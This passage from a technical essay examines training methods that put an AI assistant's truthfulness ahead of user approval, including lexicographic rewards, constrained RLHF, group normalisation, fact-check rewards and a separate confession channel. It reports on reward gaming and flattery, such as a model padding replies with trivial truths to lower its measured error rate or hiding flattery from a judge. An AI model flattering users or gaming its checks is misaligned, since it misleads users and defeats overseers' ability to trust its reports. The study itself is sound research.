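The reward models discussed so far learn one score from people's choices. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) presents a method, LORI, that learns several scores and their order of priority. It allows for random error and a tolerance.

For each score rᵢ, the probability that a rater considers reply x significantly better than reply y is

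1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ)))

Here εᵢ is the tolerance, and a larger αᵢ means less random error. The probability that she considers x significantly worse has the same form with x and y exchanged. What remains is the probability that she sees no significant difference. With two scores, the probability that she chooses x is then

P(x better on the first) + P(no difference on the first) × P(x better on the second)

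With one score and no tolerance, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose truthfulness and approval both have a tolerance of 0.1 and α ≈ 22, the values in LORI's first test. The accurate reply and the cheerful remark tie on truthfulness, but the rater judges the accurate reply more truthful 10 per cent of the time and the cheerful remark more truthful another 10 per cent. In the other 80 per cent, she decides by approval and almost always chooses the cheerful remark, so she chooses it about 90 per cent of the time in total. She almost always chooses the accurate reply over the flattering one.

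Hüyük and colleagues fit the model by adjusting the scores, tolerances and priorities together to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Nobody has to specify in advance what the scores measure. Because the model includes tolerances, it can also reproduce cycles that a single score can't. In their example, each of three points is more likely than not to beat the next in the cycle. For two of the three comparisons, this holds only after the probability that the rater sees no difference on either score is divided evenly between the two points. Before that, the probability of each of those two wins is about 48 per cent.

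The first test used simulated cancer patients, and the aim was to shrink the tumour while keeping the average white blood cell count above 5. The first reward was the average count, capped at 5, and the second was the negative of the average tumour volume. From 1,000 noisy comparisons of treatment histories, LORI learned to predict new comparisons with 92.4 per cent accuracy, against 89.1 per cent for a method that learned a single reward. The simulated experts preferred LORI's treatment plans to the original clinicians' plans 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.7 per cent for the single-reward method's plans and 75.1 per cent for the best possible plans.

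The advantage is modest, and LORI's accuracy varied by 2.7 points across only five repetitions. When the simulated experts followed a single weighted sum, the two methods predicted their choices about equally well, so allowing for a priority the experts didn't have made little difference to accuracy.

The second test used real liver transplant decisions from the United States in 2019, with nearly 2.5 million comparisons between patients. The single reward gave fixed weights to need and benefit, so about 104 extra days of expected benefit could make up for 65 days of greater need. LORI's first score depended almost entirely on need, and its second on benefit. With the tolerance it learned, almost no amount of benefit could make up for a difference in need of more than 65 days. This matches the allocation system, which offers organs to the sickest patients first and lets doctors decline them.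 LORI's description is plausible, but there was no known correct answer to check it against.

LORI can recover a strict priority that raters follow with random error, but it can't determine whether they put truth first. If raters consistently mistake confidence for accuracy, the first score it learns will reward confidence.

### Raters who misreport on purpose

Raters can also mislabel replies deliberately. A strict priority gives them a reason to, because a truthfulness label outranks everybody's approval. Suppose five raters judge two replies that are both true. Four of them mark both as true and prefer the second. The fifth prefers the first, so he marks the second as false. The average truthfulness scores are 1 and 0.8, so the strict rule selects the first reply even though four of the five raters prefer the second.

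Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who misreport their preferences to steer the final policy in their favour. They show that a single such rater can make an existing method that maximises average welfare produce an almost arbitrarily bad policy. In their example, the rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody, including the rater, cares about, and this shifts the whole policy in the rater's favour.

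A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare. They derive this from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

They propose a compromise that estimates each rater's reward separately, takes the median of each coefficient, and chooses a policy cautiously to allow for estimation error. Raters are left with only a small incentive to misreport, and that incentive shrinks as the amount of data grows. Medians also help in the example with five raters, where the median truthfulness label is 1 for both replies, so they stay tied on truthfulness and approval decides between them.

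The guarantee assumes that policies can vary each feature independently, which may not hold for truthfulness and approval. If the assistant can only be accurate or flatter, every gain in truthfulness lowers approval, so no policy scores high on both. The median also protects only against errors by a minority of raters. If three of the five raters mark the second reply as false, its median label is 0.

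## Which training methods keep truthfulness and approval apart?

A developer with a reliable truthfulness score still has to decide how training should use it alongside approval. A few methods never add the two scores together. Most do at some point, and truthfulness can then get a very different weight from the one the developer chose.

### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

In 1998, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári published an algorithm that learns a separate set of estimates for each aim. Q_T(s, a) is the discounted truthfulness the system can expect if it gives reply a in situation s and then follows its policy, and Q_A(s, a) is the same for approval. To choose a reply, the algorithm keeps those with the highest Q_T and picks the one among them with the highest Q_A. After each reply, it moves both estimates towards what it has just observed:

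Q_T(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_T(s, a) + α [T + γ max Q_T(s′, a′)]

Q_A(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_A(s, a) + α [A + γ max Q_A(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate and s′ is the next situation. The maximum for truthfulness covers every reply a′, but the one for approval covers only replies that tie for the highest Q_T. If the user's next question is also about her savings, the most approval a truthful reply can get is 0.7, from the cheerful remark. Without the restriction, Q_A would include the 0.9 for a flattering reply that the policy will never give.

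Since learned estimates almost never tie exactly, later versions allow some slack. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, Wray and colleagues (2015) developed a lexicographic form of value iteration, which calculates values from known transition probabilities, and proved that it converges if each objective has some slack. Skalse and colleagues keep every reply whose Q_T is within a tolerance τ of the best, which avoids the cycles described in the previous section.

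They prove that their algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the numbers of states and actions are finite, the system tries every action in every state infinitely often, and τ is smaller than any difference between two actions' true Q-values. The last condition makes sense if it refers only to nonzero differences. Otherwise it could never hold when two replies tie on truthfulness, because the smallest difference would be zero. The smallest nonzero difference is the gap δ measured between actions instead of policies, and the developer usually doesn't know its size.

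Skalse and colleagues also guarantee that, for any τ, the policy in the limit loses at most τ/(1 − γ) in truthfulness return. A small tolerance at each step can therefore add up to a substantial loss over a long horizon. With τ = 0.01, the maximum loss is 0.1 when γ = 0.9 and 1 when γ = 0.99. One false statement at the start of the conversation would cause a loss of 1.

The priority applies to the expected total truthfulness reward, so the algorithm could still learn to flatter the touchy user from the first section to keep her talking. But the algorithm allows a separate discount for each reward. With a discount of 0 for truthfulness, Q_T counts only the present reply, and the rule puts truthfulness first for each statement.

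The main weakness for an assistant is that the convergence proof requires trying every possible reply infinitely often, and no system can try every 200-word reply even once. Neural networks can estimate Q-values for untried replies, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks. The algorithm also has to try falsehoods to learn what reward they get, and Skalse and colleagues say their methods don't guarantee safety during learning.

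Their second family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly, as training for language models usually does. It first raises the expected truthfulness K_T as far as it can, to some level k. It then raises expected approval K_A while keeping K_T at or above k − τ. A multiplier λ enforces this condition:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(k − τ − K_T))

If truthfulness falls below the required level, λ rises and the next updates put more weight on truthfulness. In practice both stages run at once, with a learning rate b_T for truthfulness and a smaller one, b_A, for approval. Each update follows

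(b_T + λb_A) × gradient of K_T + b_A × gradient of K_A

This is the gradient of a weighted sum with w = b_T/b_A + λ. The convergence proof requires b_A/b_T to shrink towards zero, so w grows without bound during training, though it can grow slowly. If b_T is t^−0.6 and b_A is t^−0.9 after t updates, b_T/b_A is about 8 after 1,000 updates and 63 after a million. At each update the method follows a weighted sum, and truthfulness has strict priority only in the limit.

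The lexicographic method's guarantees are only as strong as those of the algorithm it builds on. If that algorithm finds a local optimum for a single reward, the lexicographic version finds a local lexicographic optimum, which for a large network could be far from the best policy.

Skalse and colleagues tested both families on three control tasks, where the algorithms had to minimise a safety cost first and maximise a reward second. In CartSafe, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, the value-based version earned the most reward of the safer policies. In GridNav, a maze with unsafe squares, the value-based version was the safest method but earned no reward. The policy-gradient versions earned the most reward there and were about as safe as most of the other methods. In a task that involved driving through a busy junction, no method had noticeably fewer collisions than a random driver,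 though several learned to reach their destination more often.

Skalse and colleagues describe this last result as failing gracefully, because the algorithms moved on to the second objective when the first was too hard. In an assistant, the same failure would be a serious problem, because if it couldn't learn to be more truthful, it would move on to learning how to win approval.

### Constraints with a learned multiplier

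A developer can also choose the level of truthfulness in advance. The best-known method of this kind for language models is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023 for helpfulness and harm. It trains one model to predict how helpful a reply is and another to predict how harmful it is, then maximises expected helpfulness while keeping expected harm within a set limit.

To apply this to truthfulness, let the cost of a reply be 1 − T and the budget be d. Training maximises A − λ(1 − T), which ranks replies in the same way as λT + A. The multiplier λ is therefore the weight w, except that training adjusts it:

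λ ← max(0, λ + η(expected cost − d))

Suppose d is 0.05, the step size η is 0.1, and the assistant can give only the accurate reply or the flattering one. Below λ = 0.6 the best policy always flatters, so λ rises by 0.095 per update. Above 0.6 the best policy is always accurate, so λ falls by 0.005 per update. If the policy adjusts fully each time, λ hovers around 0.6, and the policy flatters in about one update out of 20. The average meets the budget, but a developer who stopped training while λ was below 0.6 would have an assistant that always flatters.

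The usual penalty for drifting from the original model smooths this out. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and an original model equally likely to give either reply, the multiplier that meets the budget exactly is

λ = 0.6 + 0.1 ln((1 − d)/d)

This is 0.89 for a budget of 5 per cent, 1.06 for 1 per cent and 1.29 for 0.1 per cent. No finite λ meets a budget of zero.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea without retraining the model. Its method, LARA, samples replies to a small set of prompts to estimate the expected cost at different values of λ. The expected cost never rises as λ rises, so a binary search finds the right value. The developer can then generate several replies to each new question and select the one with the highest combined score.

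In experiments, LARA improved the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Its best version, which selects among complete replies, performed nearly as well as methods that retrain the model. But selecting the best of several replies doesn't necessarily use the budget exactly. In the savings example with a 5 per cent budget, the accurate reply has the higher combined score, so selection from eight samples returns flattery only if all eight are flattering, which has a probability of 1 in 256.

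Chittepu and colleagues describe λ as a shadow price, the amount of helpfulness worth giving up for one unit less harm. They show that if λ is above zero at the optimum, expected harm equals the permitted limit. If the developer sets that limit at 5 per cent falsehoods, the assistant will then produce 5 per cent on average. If the assistant meets the limit without a penalty, λ falls to zero and training no longer rewards truthfulness.

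The theory also requires some policy to have an expected cost strictly below the budget. If cost is the share of false replies, a budget of zero violates this requirement because the share can't be negative. If the budget is lower than any policy can reach, λ keeps rising and training approaches a strict priority, which brings the problems of very large weights. The lexicographic policy-gradient method avoids this by setting k based on what training has already achieved.

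### Preference pairs that put honesty first

Self-Priority Alignment, which Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, designed for high-stakes questions, puts the priority into the training data. It works in five steps:

1. The model writes three or five replies to a prompt and scores each from 1 to 10 for honesty and for helpfulness. (In other experiments, harmlessness takes the place of honesty.)
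2. The model uses these replies and scores to write one improved reply, which it also scores.
3. A filter drops the prompt unless the improved reply beats every other reply on both scores. A further check drops prompts whose scores vary too much or carry no information.
4. The remaining replies form pairs. The preferred reply is the more honest one or, if they tie on honesty, the more helpful one. The differences in the two scores must add up to at least a set margin.
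5. The developer trains the model to make the preferred reply in each pair more probable, adjusting for length so that long replies don't gain an advantage.

On HoneSet, a set of questions about honesty, GPT-4o judged the results on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Honesty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.30 | 7.75 |
| Trained to imitate the preferred replies | 6.11 | 7.66 |
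| Trained on the pairs, all with equal weight | 7.74 | 7.72 |
| Full method | 7.75 | 7.83 |

With the full method, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 7.18 for honesty and 7.82 for helpfulness. Llama's honesty score rose by 1.45 points with no loss of helpfulness. That is a good result for training on only 400 HoneSet prompts without human labels. But a language model assigned these scores. In pairwise comparisons of Llama's replies, its judgements matched those of human annotators 86 per cent of the time on honesty and 76 per cent on helpfulness.

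The full method also weights the pairs. Let S be a reply's honesty score plus its helpfulness score. A pair gets the weight

(|S(preferred) − S(rejected)| / average difference)^α

where α is between 1 and 4. This formula ignores the priority. Suppose one reply is a point more honest than another and a point less helpful. The rule in step 4 prefers it, and the pair passes a margin of 2, but the sums are equal, so the weight is zero. Training learns nothing from this pair, even though it is exactly the kind of case that a priority is meant to settle.

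The weights can also emphasise the wrong comparison. Suppose the accurate reply scores 10 for honesty and 3 for helpfulness, the cheerful remark 10 and 7, and the flattering reply 1 and 9. The accurate reply's total is 3 points higher than the flattering reply's (13 against 10). The cheerful remark's total is 4 points higher than the accurate reply's (17 against 13), although the two are equally honest. With α = 4, the second pair counts about three times as much as the first.

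The filter would discard the savings prompt because no improved reply could beat a 10 for honesty. Even if the honesty scores were lower, the improved reply would have to be both more honest and more helpful than flattery. The filter keeps a prompt only if the model can write a reply that is better on both measures, so training largely avoids questions where the model must choose between honesty and helpfulness. This may partly explain why helpfulness didn't fall.

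Huang and colleagues offer a proof that their method captures the lexicographic order, but the proof concerns a loss they didn't use. It assumes that training fits the utility λ × honesty + helpfulness with a large λ, and it requires λ to be above 20 for whole-number scores from 1 to 10. By the bound D/δ, any λ above 9 is enough, because helpfulness scores differ by at most 9 and unequal honesty scores by at least 1. The loss they did use contains no λ, so neither threshold applies to it.

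A comparison on safety questions gives better evidence that the ordering helps. Huang and colleagues built pairs from weighted sums of harmlessness and helpfulness and trained a model on them with the same loss. With weights of 9 to 1, the model matched their method's harmlessness score of 9.90 but scored 6.17 for helpfulness, compared with 7.14 for their method. But harmlessness didn't rise steadily with its weight. It was 9.87 with weights of 6 to 4 and only 9.30 with 8 to 2, so noise may account for some of the difference.

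### What group normalisation does to the weights

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO generates a group of replies, scores them, and turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If the reward is wT + A, the effect of w depends on which replies are in the group.

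Suppose w is 100 and the group contains only the accurate reply and the cheerful remark. Their rewards are 100.3 and 100.7, and their advantages are −1 and 1. The term 100T is the same for both and cancels, so approval determines the whole update. If the group also contains the flattering reply, its standard deviation rises from 0.2 to about 47. The advantages become 0.703 for the accurate reply, 0.711 for the cheerful remark and −1.414 for the flattering reply. The advantages of the two true replies now differ by about 0.009 instead of 2.

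This behaves much like a strict priority within each prompt: truthfulness dominates when the replies differ in truth, and otherwise approval has its full effect. It also eases the earlier problem of learning from approval when w is large, because prompts that no longer produce falsehoods give a strong signal about approval.

A large w makes the reward sensitive to small errors in T. In the previous section, the accurate reply scored 0.981 and the cheerful remark 0.978. That error of 0.003 outweighs the approval gap of 0.4 once w exceeds about 133, and GRPO then magnifies it into advantages of 1 and −1.

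Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that in GRPO, each reward component's effective weight is its weight multiplied by its standard deviation in the group and divided by the standard deviation of the combined reward. Raising a learned multiplier therefore changes the combined standard deviation, and so the effective weight of every other component.

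They propose normalising each component separately and then combining them with the multipliers. They tested this in a grid world with limits of 1 per cent on stepping into lava and on running the battery low. Learning was more stable than when they combined the rewards before normalising. They also report that the method met constraints better in a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, and that task performance was as good or better. But they acknowledge that separate normalisation doesn't preserve the original constrained objective exactly.

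Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same kind of separate normalisation with fixed weights. GDPO normalises each reward within the group, adds the weighted results, and then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts. They designed it to fix a loss of information in GRPO. With two replies and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better reply scores higher on one reward or on both. GDPO gives a larger advantage to a reply that scores higher on both.

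GDPO generally did better than GRPO in the paper's experiments. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to use software tools reached 32.8 per cent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO. It used the correct format in 80.7 per cent of cases with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO.

Separate normalisation can make things worse, though, for a designer who wants truth first. The table gives the advantages for a group of three replies with w = 1, before GDPO's rescaling across the batch. In the last two rows, the assistant gets its approval score only if the reply is true.

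| Method | Accurate | Cheerful | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.00 | 1.22 | −1.22 |
| GDPO | −0.63 | 0.97 | −0.35 |
| GRPO, approval only if true | 0.41 | 0.96 | −1.38 |
| GDPO, approval only if true | 0.59 | 1.99 | −2.58 |

Under plain GDPO, the flattering reply gets a higher advantage than the accurate one, even though the accurate reply has the higher wT + A. GDPO divides T by its standard deviation in the group (0.47) and A by its own (0.25), which gives approval more weight relative to truthfulness. For the accurate reply to rank higher in this group, w has to exceed 1.13 instead of 0.6, and this threshold would differ in other groups.

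Liu and colleagues also give an example in which two of three replies earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. The totals are equal, so GRPO gives every reply an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO yields nonzero advantages, which is true for each reward separately, but with equal weights the two advantages cancel for every reply. If the rewards are truth and approval, they conflict completely in this example, and GDPO provides a training signal only if the developer weights them differently.

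With GDPO, a large w brings back the problem that GRPO had eased. If w is 100 and half the groups in a batch contain falsehoods, the batch has a standard deviation of about 71. In a group containing only the accurate reply and the cheerful remark, GDPO's rescaling then shrinks their advantages from −1 and 1 to about −0.014 and 0.014. GDPO also magnifies small errors in T more readily than GRPO. If two equally true replies get truthfulness scores of 0.981 and 0.978, the error determines their ranking for any w above 1 under GDPO, but only for w above 133 under GRPO. Scoring truthfulness as exactly 0 or 1 avoids this, since equally true replies then tie.

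### Paying for approval only if the reply is true

Liu and colleagues found that weights alone did not reliably set priorities when one objective was much easier to learn than the other. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve mathematics problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens. The model learned to be brief first, at the expense of correct answers. Lowering the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect, and the model clearly started to write longer answers only at 0.25. If pleasing people is easier to learn than being right, approval could dominate training in the same way.

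To address this, they gave the reward for brevity only if the answer was correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five sets of problems before and after this change.

| Problems | GRPO, plain | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, plain | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 50.2 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |
| AMC | 83.8 | 82.9 | 84.0 | 85.9 |
| MATH | 94.1 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
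| Minerva | 53.2 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 53.4 |
| Olympiad | 60.2 | 59.1 | 59.7 | 60.8 |

The results are less decisive than Liu and colleagues' claim that conditioning forces the model to maximise the preferred reward first and completely solves the problem of the easier reward. With GDPO, accuracy rose on three sets, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on another. With GRPO, it rose only on AIME. The gains also came with longer answers, and on AIME the share over the length limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent with GDPO and from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent with GRPO. Conditioning did make the effect of the weights more predictable, because lowering the weight on brevity now led steadily to longer answers.

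For truth and approval, the conditional reward is w + A for a true reply and 0 for a false one. Any positive w gives a true reply more reward than a false one, so the designer doesn't need to know how much approval flattery gains. This is why the accurate reply scores higher than the flattering one in the last two rows of the table of advantages.

The improvement is much smaller when the assistant is unsure. Suppose the developer gives the reward for the two interest-rate forecasts from the first section after the outcome is known, and approval doesn't depend on the outcome. The expected rewards are 0.90(w + 0.3) and 0.89(w + 0.9), so w has to exceed 53 for the first forecast to have the higher expected reward. It had to exceed 60 without the condition that approval counts only when the forecast is right. The required weight still grows without limit as the gap in truthfulness narrows, as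 it must for any single reward.

The condition can also depend on something other than truth. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) train image-captioning models with GDPO-style normalisation and separate rewards for correct details, coverage and good writing. The writing reward counts only if the caption's length is within a set range relative to a reference caption. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved on all three of their benchmarks. But a well-written caption of acceptable length still earns the writing reward when its details are false, so this condition doesn't put truth first.

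### Automatic fact checks

To reward approval only if a reply is true, a developer needs an automatic check that works on millions of replies. *VeriScore*, a fact-checking method, extracts the verifiable claims from a reply, compares each with retrieved documents, and calculates the percentage that are correct. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compares a stricter reward with VeriScore and with a language model's rating of overall quality. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes this stricter reward as 1 if the checker finds no contradiction with the retrieved evidence and 0 otherwise.

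A reply with 19 correct claims and one false one scores 0.95 on a simple percentage and 0 on the strict check. A model can also lower its measured error rate by adding true but unimportant statements, as *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes. If one of five claims is false, adding 15 trivial truths raises the percentage score from 0.8 to 0.95 without correcting anything, while the strict score stays at 0.

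The strict check has its own gaps. It passes replies with no factual claims, as well as the cheerful remark. It can also pass a false claim, because it only looks for contradictions. If the assistant falsely says that it looked up the bank's terms, no document is likely to contradict it.

Multiplying approval by the result of the check doesn't create a strict priority either. Suppose each claim has an independent 2 per cent chance of being false. A reply with 20 claims then passes about 67 per cent of the time, and one more claim multiplies that chance by 0.98. Adding the claim raises the expected reward if it increases approval by more than about 2 per cent, so a large enough gain in approval can still outweigh a higher risk of error.

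*Baichuan-M3* combines a reward for medical reasoning with factual penalties, which it introduces progressively using thresholds based on the distribution of task rewards. This may help a model learn the task before the full penalty applies. But a reply that fails the factual check keeps its task reward, so a false reply can still score higher than a truthful one if that reward is large enough.

### A separate channel for honesty

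A developer can also keep the rewards apart by attaching them to different outputs. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) presents an early version of this approach. The model answers as usual, then writes a confession that reports whether it broke any instructions or took unintended shortcuts.

The confession is rewarded only for honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Boaz Barak, Gabriel Wu, Jeremy Chen and Manas Joglekar of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), compare it to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can report itself and still keep any reward its bad behaviour earned. They expect the confession reward to be harder to exploit than the answer reward.

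Suppose approval is the only reward for the answer about savings, and an honest confession earns 1. If the assistant answers accurately and reports that it has nothing to confess, it earns 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. If it flatters the user and confesses to it, it earns 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. The assistant loses no approval by confessing honestly, but the user still reads that her money will double. The confession helps her only if somebody acts on it, for example by showing it to her or withdrawing the answer.

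Penalising confessed flattery makes accuracy the best-rewarded choice only if the judge catches more than 60 per cent of false confessions, in which the assistant denies having flattered. If a penalty p is subtracted from the answer's reward whenever the assistant confesses to flattery, flattering and confessing earns 1.9 − p, which is less than the 1.3 for accuracy if p is above 0.6. But the penalty also gives the assistant a reason to hide the flattery. If the judge accepts a false confession with probability m, flattering and denying it earns 0.9 + m, which is less than 1.3 only if m is below 0.4. Without a penalty, an honest confession earns more than a false one as long as the judge catches any false ones.

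The approach also depends on the confession staying honest when the prompt discourages honesty. In a small replication, the blogger abhishuoza trained models to confess and found that their confessions stayed honest under both soft and hard pressure, and that honesty improved with training. But when the prompt explicitly told the model to claim full compliance whatever the truth, it admitted breaking the rules in only about 3 per cent of the cases where it had, and further training didn't help.

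## Should truthfulness have strict priority when the truth is uncertain?

So far the assistant has always had a reply that was certainly true. Suppose the savings user now asks whether her account is insured if the bank fails, and the assistant is 99.9 per cent sure that it is. "Yes, it's insured" has T = 0.999 and, say, A = 0.8. The assistant could also say nothing, which she would rate at A = 0.

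In Nayebi's design, an empty message gets the maximum truthfulness score, T = 1. A strict priority therefore selects silence over an answer that is 99.9 per cent likely to be true, which scores 0.999. It would still select silence if the answer were 99.9999 per cent likely to be true and the user's whole decision depended on it.

The assistant can do slightly better than staying silent by saying "Your account is either insured or not insured." This also has T = 1, and if the user rates it at 0.05, it wins the tie. Under a strict priority, the best reply is whichever statement people like most among those certain to be true, however little it tells them.

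Very few informative statements are certain. Even the accurate reply about the user's savings could be false, because the bank might cut its rate and language models sometimes get arithmetic wrong. If the assistant gives either possibility a one-in-a-million chance, the accurate reply also loses to the tautology. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the first stage of training leads to some errors even if the training text contains no mistakes. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after this stage.

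A large weight w on truthfulness leads to the same result. Silence scores w and the insurance answer scores 0.999w + 0.8, so the assistant answers only if w is below 800. If a designer sets w to 1,000 to imitate a strict priority, the assistant stays silent.

### How training scores "I don't know"

The designer can choose the T that silence gets, s, which doesn't have to be 1. A tautology counts as silence because it doesn't answer the question. An answer's T is its probability of being true, so under a strict priority the assistant answers whenever that probability is above s. With s = 1 it never gives an uncertain answer, with s = 0 it always guesses, and with s = 0.5 it answers if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

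Most tests of language models set s to 0. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues compare this with a school exam that has no penalty for wrong answers. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one says it doesn't know, while the other guesses and gets three right. With one point per correct answer, the model that guesses scores 73 to the other's 70, despite giving 27 false answers. If each false answer lost a point, its score would fall to 46, while the other model would still have 70. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring because they don't think a few extra tests for false statements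 can offset the many that penalise uncertainty.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tried both kinds of scoring as a training reward. The binary reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, equivalent to s = 0. The three-valued reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of uncertainty and −1 for a false answer, equivalent to s = 0.5. The table shows average results for Llama-3.1-8B on four question-answering benchmarks, with and without retrieved documents.

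| Training | Correct | False | Declined | Correct minus false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With documents: none | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| With documents: binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| With documents: three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |
| Without documents: none | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | −20.9 |
| Without documents: binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | −26.7 |
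| Without documents: three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 10.5 |

The binary reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated "I don't know". With documents, the three-valued reward produced a correct-answer rate 7.8 points lower and a false-answer rate 28.9 points lower. That trade is worthwhile to anyone who thinks a false answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good.

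A model that never answered would score 0 in the last column, which is better than the original Llama model scored without documents. On MuSiQue, where the models did worst, both Llama and a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored slightly below zero even when trained with the three-valued reward, whether or not they had documents.

Strict priority would rank some of these models differently. Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, which trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions that it can't answer. Without documents, the Qwen model answered 11.3 per cent of questions falsely and 9.8 per cent correctly after R-Tuning. After training with the three-valued reward, it answered 12.9 per cent falsely and 18.6 per cent correctly. A designer who gives strict priority to minimising false answers has to choose R-Tuning, although it produces about half as many correct answers. She would also have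 to rank a model that never answers above both.

Wei and colleagues trained with GRPO, which compares each reply's reward with the average of its group. If a group contains only false answers and admissions of uncertainty, the binary reward gives them all −1 and the model learns nothing from them. With the three-valued reward, an admission of uncertainty gets a positive advantage whenever false answers outnumber correct ones, because the group's average is then below zero. For example, training encourages "I don't know" in a group that also has one correct answer and five false ones. Wei and colleagues write that training discourages abstention in any group that contains a correct answer, but by their own formula this is true only if correct answers outnumber false ones.

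They also designed a variant in which s depends on the question. If none of 256 sampled answers is correct, the reward for admitting uncertainty rises to 1. This makes admitting uncertainty the best reply, which is sensible because the model is very unlikely to answer such a question correctly.

Developers can also add abstention without changing the reward. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports tests of such a system. In the first, the system correctly answered or correctly declined 96 to 98 per cent of 50 questions, depending on the model. But with two of the three models, it declined 10 per cent of the questions it could have answered. In a second test, all 100 questions called for abstention, so a system that never answered would have got a perfect score.

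### The problem of risk

Lowering the score for silence means accepting some falsehoods in exchange for useful answers. A designer who still wants an absolute rule against falsehood must decide what the rule requires when a statement is only probably true. Moral philosophers face the same problem with rules such as "never kill an innocent person". Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the problem against theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended it to every view on which one kind of reason always outweighs another.

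Huemer considers an act that might break the rule, and finds only three policies available. The first is to forbid the act if there is any risk of breaking the rule. But there is nearly always some risk. Anything you do might break a promise you have forgotten, so an absolute rule against breaking promises would forbid everything. An assistant that followed this policy would have to answer with the tautology.

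The second option is to forbid an act only if it is certain to break the rule. The rule then almost never applies. If the assistant assigned even a tiny probability to a huge rise in interest rates, it could tell the user that her money will double.

The third is to set a limit on the risk, such as 1 per cent. This can give conflicting verdicts when risks add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* recounts Jackson and Smith's example. Two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each of them only by shooting him. Your moral theory lets you kill a deliberate attacker but never someone who doesn't realise what he is doing. The chance that each skier is innocent is just below your limit, so you may shoot each of them when you consider him separately. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent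 is above the limit, so you may not shoot both.

Conversations have this structure all the time. Suppose the limit on the chance of a falsehood is 1 per cent, and each sentence has an independent 0.6 per cent chance of being false. The assistant may write either of two sentences alone, but a reply containing both has a 1.2 per cent chance of including a falsehood, which exceeds the limit. With 100 sentences, that chance is about 45 per cent.

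If the designer applied the limit to the whole conversation, whether the assistant may answer a question would depend on how much it had already said. Huemer finds the same oddity in criminal trials, where a juror who had convicted someone on slightly doubtful evidence would need stronger evidence to convict the next time. Applying the limit to all conversations together would not work, because even if each statement had a one-in-a-million chance of being false, a billion statements would include about 1,000 falsehoods.

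### Do probability limits survive the objection?

One defence, which the Stanford entry attributes to Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, applies the limit separately to each person at risk. You may then shoot both skiers, because neither faces too high a chance of being killed while innocent. Huemer replies with the example of a soldier who can end a war in several ways. With a limit of 10 per cent, the soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent. But he may destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, and kill a million innocent people, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10 per cent.

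A limit of 1 per cent per user would be just as odd for an assistant. It would forbid giving one person an answer with a 1.1 per cent chance of being false, but allow giving a million people answers with a 0.9 per cent chance each, which would mislead about 9,000 of them. The defence also fails when one person faces several risks. Huemer suggests that such cases are rarer, but they are normal in a conversation, because every sentence goes to the same user.

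Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, offers a better defence, starting with the complaint that any limit is arbitrary. He uses the principle of stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. It is hard to think of a reason to choose the dominated option.

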